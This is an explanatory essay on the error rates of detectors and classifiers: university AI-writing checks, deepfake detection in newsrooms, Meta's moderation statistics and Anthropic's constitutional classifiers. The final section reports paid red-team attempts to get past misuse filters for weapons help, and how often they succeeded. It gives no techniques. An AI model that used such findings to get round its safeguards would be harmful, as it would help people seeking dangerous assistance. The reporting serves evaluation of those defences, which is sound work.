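Students at Melbourne can't see the score or highlighted text in Turnitin, which the university attributes to system constraints. Under the OIA's advice, a university would have to give students the Turnitin report before asking them to respond to an allegation. Melbourne is outside the OIA's jurisdiction, but accused students there have the same need to see the report.

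After a university switches off its detector, instructors can still report an essay because it seems too polished, and nobody has measured how often those suspicions are wrong at Waterloo or Curtin. Supervising assessments avoids the problem for some courses. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton's scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. Supervised exams can't replace every dissertation or long research paper, though, and oral examinations take staff time.

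The choice between the two policies depends partly on how often a flag leads to evidence like Petrie's. A university could review its closed cases and count how many findings would stand without the score. If most would, the detector is providing useful leads. If few would, the sole-evidence rule has little effect in practice, and switching the detector off would mainly prevent findings that the university could not justify.

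## Fact-checkers and newsrooms

A fact-checker often starts with a copy of a copy, posted by someone who did not make it, while thousands of people are sharing it. This makes the source harder to question than in a university case, where the student is known. Fact-checkers also rate a *claim*, such as "this photo shows a robbery in Paris last night", whereas a detector analyzes only the file.

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about how they reach a verdict. The fact-checkers first pick a claim that is spreading and evidence could settle. They then look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statements or the person who seems to have started the claim, and check whether each source is relevant, sound and unaltered. Colleagues and editors challenge the draft, and at one Polish organisation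 the whole team has to agree before an article appears. The published rating may be a label such as "false", or a sentence or two explaining which parts of the claim are true.

Fact-checkers usually use a detector's score to help decide whether a picture or recording is synthetic, and the score sometimes ends up in the published rating. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (December 2026) reported that two tools had found the photo at least 99% likely to contain AI-generated content. The article also included the original photo from June 2025, which shows Trump alone. The original is better evidence because readers can compare the two pictures without knowing either tool's error rate.

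Even a correct score may not settle whether the event shown in an image happened. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) rated a picture of a couple standing in their underwear near masked rioters as AI-made, but called the robbery unconfirmed. Somebody may have used AI to illustrate a real crime or an invented one, and a detector cannot tell which.

### What fact-checkers want from a detector

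Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed run the same file through more than one detector or look for a better copy. One Indian fact-checker described being about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated, then becoming more confident because the tool gave a high confidence score. Others didn't know how the tools calculated their percentages, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a 70% score alone would make him more sceptical, but that it would be amazing if the output read "I'm only 70% sure because..." and then gave a specific weakness in the evidence.

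The fact-checkers interviewed wanted a tool to list the sources it had checked, explain its steps in terms a journalist would recognise, and point to the exact seconds of audio or frames of video that looked wrong. Seven of the ten also wanted to know where a tool and its training data came from, partly because many tools handle African accents and languages other than English badly. Fact-checkers want these details because they publish their steps so that readers can repeat them, and nobody outside a closed system can check its score. Some also avoid paid tools because readers couldn't use them. The sample was small, and the interviews date from mid-2024, but the complaint about unexplained percentages also appears in guides for journalists.

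CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide from Columbia University's Tow Center, points out that a result of "70 percent human" does not show which parts of a photo someone changed or whether the change affects its meaning. It also describes a 2024 University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on a deepfake detector, especially when its result matched their first instinct or when their other checks were inconclusive. In the second situation, the score may be their only evidence, so an error is unlikely to be caught before publication.

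### Gauges, copies and conflicting results

In August 2025, two media innovation managers at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested three audio detectors on ten clips, some natural, some AI-generated and some mixed. According to DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, Hiya got four right and three wrong, and was inconclusive on three. Deepfake Total got seven right and one wrong, and was inconclusive on two. The third tool, DeepFake-O-Meter, offers six audio models, whose estimates for a single clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%. The testers couldn't count its results as right or wrong because they had no basis for choosing a model.

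Hiya shows a gauge with one percentage for the whole clip and a bar graph that marks suspicious passages, and the two can conflict. If somebody inserts one cloned sentence into a genuine four-minute speech, the gauge may point to "authentic" even though the graph marks that sentence. Deepfake Total analyses at most 120 seconds, which the user selects, so it can miss the cloned sentence.

Ten clips are too few to rank the tools. The testers also converted every file to MP3, a compressed format, which may have removed some of the traces that detectors rely on. They themselves advise journalists to find the original file, because sharing and editing weaken those traces.

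A detector can give different results for different copies of the same file. In February 2024, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* tested a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. A downloaded version was rated 74% "likely to be fake", but a recording of the same call was rated "highly likely real". Cropping and rescaling a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon also changed the result to real. Detectors have changed since then, but newsrooms still receive screenshots and files that messaging apps have compressed.

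Newer image detectors also disagree. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test in which the company NewsGuard made two AI-edited versions of each of 15 genuine photos related to the Iran war. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. For four of the detectors, the table gives the number of images rated at least 50% likely to be AI-generated.

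| Detector | Genuine photos (of 15) | Light edits (of 15) | Heavy edits (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

A fifth detector, Hive, also flagged none of the genuine photos and four of the light edits. At least one tool's result differed from the rest on 35 of the 45 images. Some of these differences come from how the tools define manipulation. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that its model counts any AI filter as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said its base model is meant to detect images that are fully generated or heavily edited. A newsroom that doesn't know which definition each tool uses can't tell whether conflicting results come from different assessments of the photo or different definitions of "AI-generated".

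The sample is small, so a detector that flagged none of the 15 genuine photos could still wrongly flag up to about 18% of genuine photos overall. But between 6 and 10 of the 15 got at least one "AI" result, depending on how much the tools' errors overlapped, which shows how easily someone could discredit a real photo by trying one detector after another.

### A headline that named Google

On January 22, 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photo of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest and looking composed. About half an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong crying. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how the news site checked the second image.

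Its journalists saved the White House file from X and made another copy, which they cropped and re-encoded. They uploaded both copies and Noem's version to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked it to check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images. Gemini replied that both copies of the White House image were "likely generated or modified with Google AI", at least in part, and that Noem's appeared to be the original.

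The Intercept headlined its story *White House Doctored Photo With Google AI*, omitting Gemini's "likely". A few hours later, Google told the journalists it could not reproduce the result, and they asked Gemini again. This time it called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's picture but not the White House image. It did not mention SynthID. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini reported that a SynthID analysis had found the image was not made with Google AI. The journalists had not kept the exact wording of their first question, and Google never explained the discrepancy.

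The headline claimed that somebody had altered the photo and that Google's AI had made the change. The alteration was clear from Noem's version and from Levy Armstrong's attorney, who was at the arrest and said Levy Armstrong was not crying. The White House didn't dispute that the photo had been altered, and its spokesperson answered that "the memes will continue". The claim about Google's AI depended entirely on the first Gemini result.

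Two days later, The Intercept removed "Google" from the headline. The revised article, *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), explains that Google's system "initially flagged" the image and that later tests gave different answers. The line under the headline still says an analysis "indicated" the use of Google's tools, so the correction is incomplete. Even "With AI" is a stronger claim than a comparison of the two photos can support, since an editor could have added the tears by hand. A second detector provided some backing. The digital rights group EFF notes that The New York Times ran both photos through Resemble.AI, which rated Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the other.

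The chatbot may have been at fault rather than the watermark detector. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini's answers depended on what the user had uploaded earlier in the same chat. After checking an image without a watermark, Gemini missed the watermark in a video. Nobody has established whether this affected The Intercept's tests. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

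Watermarks can still provide good evidence of AI use. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes used one to expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, and that the watermark had survived screenshots. But a watermark doesn't show what the AI did. In November 2026, Representative Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching football with his father, and OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark in it. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur family photos in the background. He also posted a version with those photos blocked out instead, and the tool found no watermark in that one. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) therefore rejected the claim that AI had generated the scene, although the watermark result was correct.

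### Asking several forensic teams

Few newsrooms employ specialists who can sort out conflicting results. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to outside forensic experts. Its pilot drew on about 40 researchers and commercial specialists, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. WITNESS explains the experts' findings in plain language, along with what might have affected them, such as background noise or a low-quality copy.

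*TRIED*, a paper by anlen and Wojciak, is based on the Force's cases between March 2023 and April 2025. In one case, journalists in Mexico tested an original photo and a deepfake with several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector labelled the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, then reached a firm conclusion about the fake. In another case, the Force's own detector wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president, and a human expert caught the error. When the experts' tools disagreed about one image, the experts traced related accounts, looked for pictures in a similar style, and concluded that the image was authentic.

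Sometimes the experts can't reach a conclusion. Their models failed on a Sudanese walkie-talkie recording whose frequencies differed from those in the training data. Audio is especially difficult because a leaked phone call has no buildings or shadows to compare with photos and can't be run through a reverse image search. Fact-checkers may have to depend mainly on a detector, even when noise or overlapping voices make it unreliable.

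From these cases, anlen and Wojciak derive six criteria for a useful detector. It should cope with the compressed and noisy files that people actually share, and explain its results and limits. Its intended users should be able to afford and operate it. It should work equally well across languages, accents and skin tones, and its developers should keep it up to date or withdraw it. It should support other verification methods, not replace them. Some of these criteria conflict, because explaining in detail how a detector works can help forgers evade it. The paper gives no error rates for the Force, so it doesn't show how often the experts are right.

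### Publishing "inconclusive"

A newsroom can leave a case undecided, much as a classifier can abstain on mid-range scores. Three of the fact-checkers in Warren's study had abandoned claims for lack of information. Others preferred to publish what they had found, because "the lack of information is also information". A newsroom can also choose wording between "fake" and "unverified". Full Fact's *Is a viral clip of JFK disagreeing with Israeli policy real* tells readers that there is no evidence the clip is real and that experts think it was likely made with AI.

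Publishing an inconclusive result avoids a false accusation or a false endorsement and shows readers which evidence is missing, but it does not necessarily protect the people involved. In January 2024, for example, people shared a recording in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. According to the CJR guide, several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified, but many also interviewed parents and other residents about it, which spread the allegation further. The principal received death threats. Investigators later found that an employee had made the recording with voice-cloning software.

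If experts rule a genuine recording "inconclusive", people can go on calling it fake. Genuine recordings may also get this result more often than fakes do, because proving that nobody manipulated a file is harder than finding signs of manipulation. Suppose experts can expose 70% of fakes but confirm only 40% of genuine recordings, and call the rest inconclusive. They would call 30% of fakes and 60% of genuine recordings inconclusive, making the result twice as likely for a genuine recording. A reader who took the result as a sign of fakery would be wrong, because it would be evidence that the recording was genuine. But the difference could shrink or reverse if forgers deliberately degrade their files.

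In March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumours that he was dead. Social media users responded with a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability of AI generation. Blachez and colleagues think a light edit that blurred the background probably caused the high score. Tuquero (2026) reported expert analyses of the video in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The forensic company GetReal found no signs of AI, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

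PolitiFact could reasonably have called the video inconclusive based on the forensic results alone. But it also compared the café's beams and shelves with a September 2025 video of the interior, and they matched. The café had also posted its own pictures of the visit. PolitiFact concluded there was "no credible evidence that Netanyahu is dead". This verdict was about the rumour and did not depend on any detector.

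The *liar's dividend* is the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photo of freshly dug graves in Minab, Iran, where US strikes had hit a school. Opposition accounts labelled the photo AI-generated, and later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim needs only to create "an interval of doubt", because the first wave of disbelief has already spread by the time anyone disproves the claim. A newsroom that waits for a conclusive forensic result can lengthen that interval.

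People have also begun to imitate forensic work to claim that photos are AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that two experts rejected the "heatmaps" an X user had presented as proof that photos of a strike in Tehran were AI-generated. One of the experts thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-made. Another account ran a real forensic technique on an Instagram screenshot of a New York Times photo, so the analysis picked up compression artifacts that don't show whether the original is authentic. The account's thread got more than 600,000 views.

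Erfan Kouchari, who photographed the Tehran strike, posted his unedited pictures beside the published versions, but expected that even raw files would not persuade his accusers. The agency that distributed his work already had better evidence in its archive, because a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken pictures of the same scene from another position seconds later.

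## Platforms: verdicts on billions of posts

A fact-checking team can spend days on one photograph. Users of Facebook and Instagram post hundreds of billions of items every three months, so Meta, which owns both, has to leave most verdicts to software. Unlike most universities and newsrooms, Meta publishes estimates of how often its verdicts are wrong.

### From score to removal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automation. Rate limits keep out bots by stopping accounts that act too fast. Matching software removes copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Classifiers handle new material by estimating how likely a post is to violate a particular policy. They then usually leave the post alone, demote it (show it to fewer people) or remove it. They also pick posts for human review.

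Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, explains that a platform may send a post to a reviewer at a lower hate speech score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If the thresholds are 60% and 95%, a post scoring 97% is removed immediately, one scoring 80% waits for a reviewer, and one scoring 30% stays up unless somebody reports it. Meta's software ranks posts awaiting review by their score, how severe the violation would be, and how fast they are spreading.

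This resembles the review band a university could use for doubtful essays, but a platform can penalize a doubtful post without deciding that it broke a rule. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed about 26,000 posts in the European Union for violent and graphic content and demoted about 285,000. Software made all of those demotions, and Meta says a demotion does not indicate a violation.

The table shows how the work was divided for some of Facebook's other rules in the same period.

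| Rule | Posts removed | Removed by software | Complaints | Posts restored after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 106,000 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 218,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 54,000 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 23,000 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 19,000 |
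| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 0.79 million |

Meta relied on people for most removals of posts whose meaning depends on context, such as threats and bullying. About a third of complaints succeeded overall, though some of the restored posts came from complaints made in an earlier period. The success rate was about 55% for nudity and 12% for hateful conduct. These are not error rates, because people may not complain if they know they broke a rule or think complaining is pointless.

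An appeal corrects a mistake only if it brings in something new. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an appeal that brought in nothing new. The Board is a panel of human rights experts that reviews Meta's decisions. In 2023, during the war in Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered its classifiers' thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza, so they removed even posts that were only slightly likely to break the rules. One of these posts contained video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. Software removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review.

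Matching software can also spread a human error. At Meta, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a list of banned images, and the software removed copies of it across the platform. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case. Meta says it now re-examines a listed item when appeals about it look abnormal.

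### Higher thresholds, fewer removals

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta would use them only to find illegal material and serious violations, and would act on other violations only after users reported them. Under the cost rule, a higher threshold means Meta now treats a wrongful removal as worse, relative to a missed violation, than it did before.

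According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Meta responded by raising thresholds, switching off some systems that made too many errors, and requiring more than one review for some removals. By the end of March, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States.

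A platform can halve its mistaken removals by removing half as many posts, even if each removed post is just as likely to be innocent. If 15 of every 100 posts it removes are innocent, removing 50 posts instead of 100 at the same precision halves the mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. These are not US figures, and Meta had also relaxed its hate speech rules, so it is unclear how much of the drop in mistakes came from better judgement and how much from judging fewer posts.

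According to the report, two problems got worse on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from a very low level, 0.06–0.07%, to about 0.09%, an increase of 29% to 50%. This happened partly because people shared more of it and partly because of the work to reduce mistakes.

The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticized Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without saying what it had done to check their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to find out whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than others, especially those at war or in crisis. The same day, it ruled that Meta should have removed three posts that advocated violence during the British riots of summer 2024, and that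 Meta had been too slow to adopt emergency measures.

The Board has therefore criticized Meta for removing too much in one crisis and too little in another. These criticisms are compatible because a crisis makes it more harmful both to leave up a call for violence and to remove footage of an attack. Knowing that there is a crisis is therefore not enough for a platform to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold.

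### How 90% and 0.1% can both be true

Later that year Meta published its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removed posts that had broken the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. It also says that Meta removed less than 1% of all content posted, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Nightingale's Post Millennial article, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's summary of the quarter gives only the percentages, but the counts fit them.

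| | Facebook | Instagram | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 36.5 million | 16.2 million | 52.7 million |
| Wrong share of removals | Under 10% | Under 13% | |
| Implied number of removals | 365 million or more | 125 million or more | 490 million or more |

Meta puts the total at "hundreds of billions" of items. If it was 200 billion, the 490 million removals were about 0.25% of it and the 52.7 million mistakes were about 0.03%. It would be correct to tell a user that fewer than one post in a thousand is removed by mistake, that about one removal in ten is a mistake, and that Meta makes more than half a million such mistakes a day.

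The 0.03% is close to a false-positive rate, because almost all posts follow the rules. It is well below the 1% that Turnitin reported for its detector in 2023. Yet the estimated precision of Turnitin's flags was also about 90%, because AI-written essays made up a much larger share of essays than rule-breaking posts do of posts. The comparison is loose, since Meta's figure covers removals after any human review and Turnitin's covers the software alone.

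An overall precision of 90% is a poor guide to precision under any single rule. Suppose a platform removes 300 million posts as spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for inciting violence with 70% precision. Overall precision is 94%, but three in ten removals for inciting violence are mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of removals under each rule by that rule's own error rate and adding up the results. If Meta has too few samples for one rule, it uses the precision of a broader group. The implied removals in the table are rough because they come from overall precision.

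Spam may also explain part of the apparent progress. The estimate for December 2024 (one or two mistakes in ten) left out large spam attacks. If the newer figure includes them and they are easy to recognize, precision would rise even if Meta judged everything else no better than before.

### Checking what was removed, and what was not

To estimate precision, Meta samples the posts it has acted on, has people label each one again as violating or not, and calculates the share that did violate a policy. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, and Meta reports a 95% confidence range. At a precision of 90%, a simple random sample of about 3,500 posts would give a range of one percentage point either way. Meta's example for a precision of 98% to 99% mistakenly describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 posts as "incorrectly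 identified as violating" instead of correctly identified.

The labellers apply Meta's rules, so the measure cannot show whether those rules are good. Meta acknowledges that labellers also make mistakes. It does not say whether they know that the company had already removed the post. If they do, automation bias could lead them to agree with the removal too readily, which would inflate the measured precision.

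Precision also doesn't measure misses, because a sample of removed posts contains none of the posts that stayed up. A platform that removed only the thousand most blatant posts of the year would have a precision near 100%. Raising a threshold usually improves precision but lets more violations through, because the platform then removes only posts with higher scores.

Meta looks for misses with a second measure, *prevalence*, the share of content views that were of violating material. It estimates this share from a random sample of views, as Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) describes. A prevalence of 0.07% means that 7 of every 10,000 views were of a violating post. Sampling views gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody saw, which is sensible if the harm comes from people seeing it. But prevalence is not the share of violations that the filters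 missed. It can rise because the filters got worse, users posted more violations, or the labellers changed their standards.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook shows how hard these causes are to separate.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
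| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence has roughly tripled since Meta raised its thresholds. If the explanation for the third quarter is right, much of the increase came from people labelling the samples differently, and the earlier figures were too low by the newer standard. Outsiders can't check this without the samples, but Meta could by having its current reviewers relabel a sample from 2024.

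A short failure can also be hard to see in a quarterly figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 increased false positives by more than 100% "during a very brief period". It doesn't give the length of the period or the number of posts affected. If the usual rate was about 570,000 wrongful removals a day, as in the quarter before, doubling it for one week would add about 4 million. The quarterly total would rise by less than 8%, and precision, rounded as usual, would hardly change.

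Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the newest figures. At the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were mistaken therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8% in nine months.

### What the European Union makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires online services to publish figures about their moderation. The European Commission lists "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated systems among these figures. Very large platforms must report twice a year and give accuracy indicators for each official EU language.

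Before the Commission standardized the reports, Meta met this duty by reporting an *automation overturn rate*, the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. For the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English. The overall rate is lower than that for any of the 24 languages, probably because it also covers actions other than those on posts, including the closing of more than 100 million accounts by software.

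Meta calls the overturn rate only an approximate guide, since some errors are never reversed and some reversals are not errors. If 10% of automated removals are wrong, and 40% of the people affected appeal and win, the overturn rate is 4%. A high rate in one language could mean that the filter makes more mistakes in that language, or that its speakers appeal more often or have their appeals reviewed more carefully.

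Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and *recall* (the true-positive rate). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first such reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the companies' own overall figures for four of the platforms.

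| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures can show 100% accuracy for a system that misses almost half of all violations if violations are rare and Meta rounded the result. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. With a recall of 52%, the software catches 520 of them and misses 480. With a precision of 96%, it also removes about 22 posts that break no rules. It makes about 502 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%.

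TikTok and Facebook may have measured different things, so their figures may not show that TikTok is much better at finding violations. The trade site Global Dating Insights reports that in the same half-year TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions. These percentages are identical to TikTok's figures for recall and precision. Its "recall" may therefore be the share of detected violations that software handled alone. That measure would leave out undetected violations, and a platform could raise it by cutting human review.

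Taken literally, YouTube's recall figure means its software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations, while its recall for advertisements was 99.96%. A difference that large may also come from how the company defined the measure, so regulators can't use the recall column to rank platforms until all of them fill it in the same way.

The breakdown by language has similar gaps. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven and Pinterest gave no breakdown, while TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead. The reports also do not match the EU's public database, in which platforms must log each moderation decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but logged no decisions as fully automated.

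The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. As with complaints to the student ombudsman, this rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall.

### Language models take over the queue

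Meta first gave large language models (LLMs) small parts of the reviewers' work. In January 2025 it was using them for a second opinion on some posts before it acted. By May it was also using them to remove posts from the review queue when the models found, with high confidence, that no rule had been broken. This leaves reviewers more time for difficult posts, but a violation that a model wrongly clears may never reach a person, and the miss would not affect precision.

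In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for review. In early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and switches only when the system consistently does better than current methods.

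LLMs had already taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report from June summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In Meta's tests, LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Some insiders said the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. One told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

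A 13% reduction in errors is modest. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts, the models are wrong about 8.7%. Meta's published precision did not fall as the models took over, which is mild evidence in their favour. Meta also credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Neither figure measures only the decisions that people used to make.

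The average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Thousands of reviewers will interpret a joke in different ways, and some will get it right, so a second review has a fair chance of correcting the first. But a single model may misclassify every copy and variant of the joke, and do so again on appeal. Much simpler software caused the same problem with the Colombian cartoon.

The models may also miss the same violations as the system that measures them. They learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, and Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to measure prevalence too. If the model that moderates posts and the model that labels the sample both overlook a violation, it will be missing from the statistics as well as the queue. Meta could detect this by having people label part of each sample without seeing either model's answer.

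In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the potential benefits of Meta's approach, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and to audit the models regularly on real decisions.

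Meta has promised that people will still make the most serious decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts from the EU alone, or about 21,000 a day, and restored about 860,000 accounts. The effect of Meta's promise depends on how many of these appeals count as final decisions and reach a person. In its first ruling on an account ban, *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board called on platforms to tell users what part automation played, let them explain their side in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases. It did not ask for a human decision every time.

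## AI companies' filters against misuse

Misuse filters look for people seeking dangerous help from an AI model, whereas other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself. A misuse filter has to decide while the model is still writing its answer, so every flag is a verdict that takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. When Facebook removes a post, by contrast, the user can complain and Meta can restore it.

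Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls its filters *constitutional classifiers*. It trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is dangerous and which is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores each *exchange*, meaning the user's request together with the answer so far. It updates the score as the model writes and stops the answer if the score reaches the threshold.

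A long answer gives such a filter many chances to go wrong, because one false alarm anywhere ends it. In training one kind of classifier, the researchers therefore averaged its raw score $z_t$ over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words):

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

A spike at a single token then has only a sixteenth of its original effect, while dangerous instructions should keep the score high for much longer.

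### A budget for refusals

Anthropic's researchers set thresholds with a version of the false-positive cap. To compare classifiers, they allowed each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT logs. They call this calibrating the classifier, but it does not turn the score into a probability. The 0.1% limit covers all refusals, not only mistaken ones, since a few WildChat users may have asked for something dangerous.

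The final system ran in the background on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and flagged 0.05% of them. The table compares it with three earlier designs. Anthropic also offered people money to get past each one. In the table, a bypass is serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

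| System | Live requests refused | Computing cost | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 28 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe (the final system) | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system's big gain is a reduction in extra computing, to about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. It refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the improvement from the 0.38% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its first constitutional classifiers in 2025, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%.

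The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to bypass is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

As with Meta's wrongful removals, readers can infer little about precision from a tiny rate across all traffic. The filter refuses 500 of every million requests. If 100 of the million are real attempts to get weapons help, at most 20% of the refusals are correct, and if only 10 are real attempts, at most 2% are correct. The paper doesn't estimate the number of real attempts.

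An AI company might act on evidence too weak for a university to act on. If missing a real attempt at misuse is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, a company that wants to minimize expected harm should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being a real attempt.

### What the cheap stage adds

Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing power. In a two-stage system, a classifier that needs less computing power checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the strong classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the first classifier's threshold can be low.

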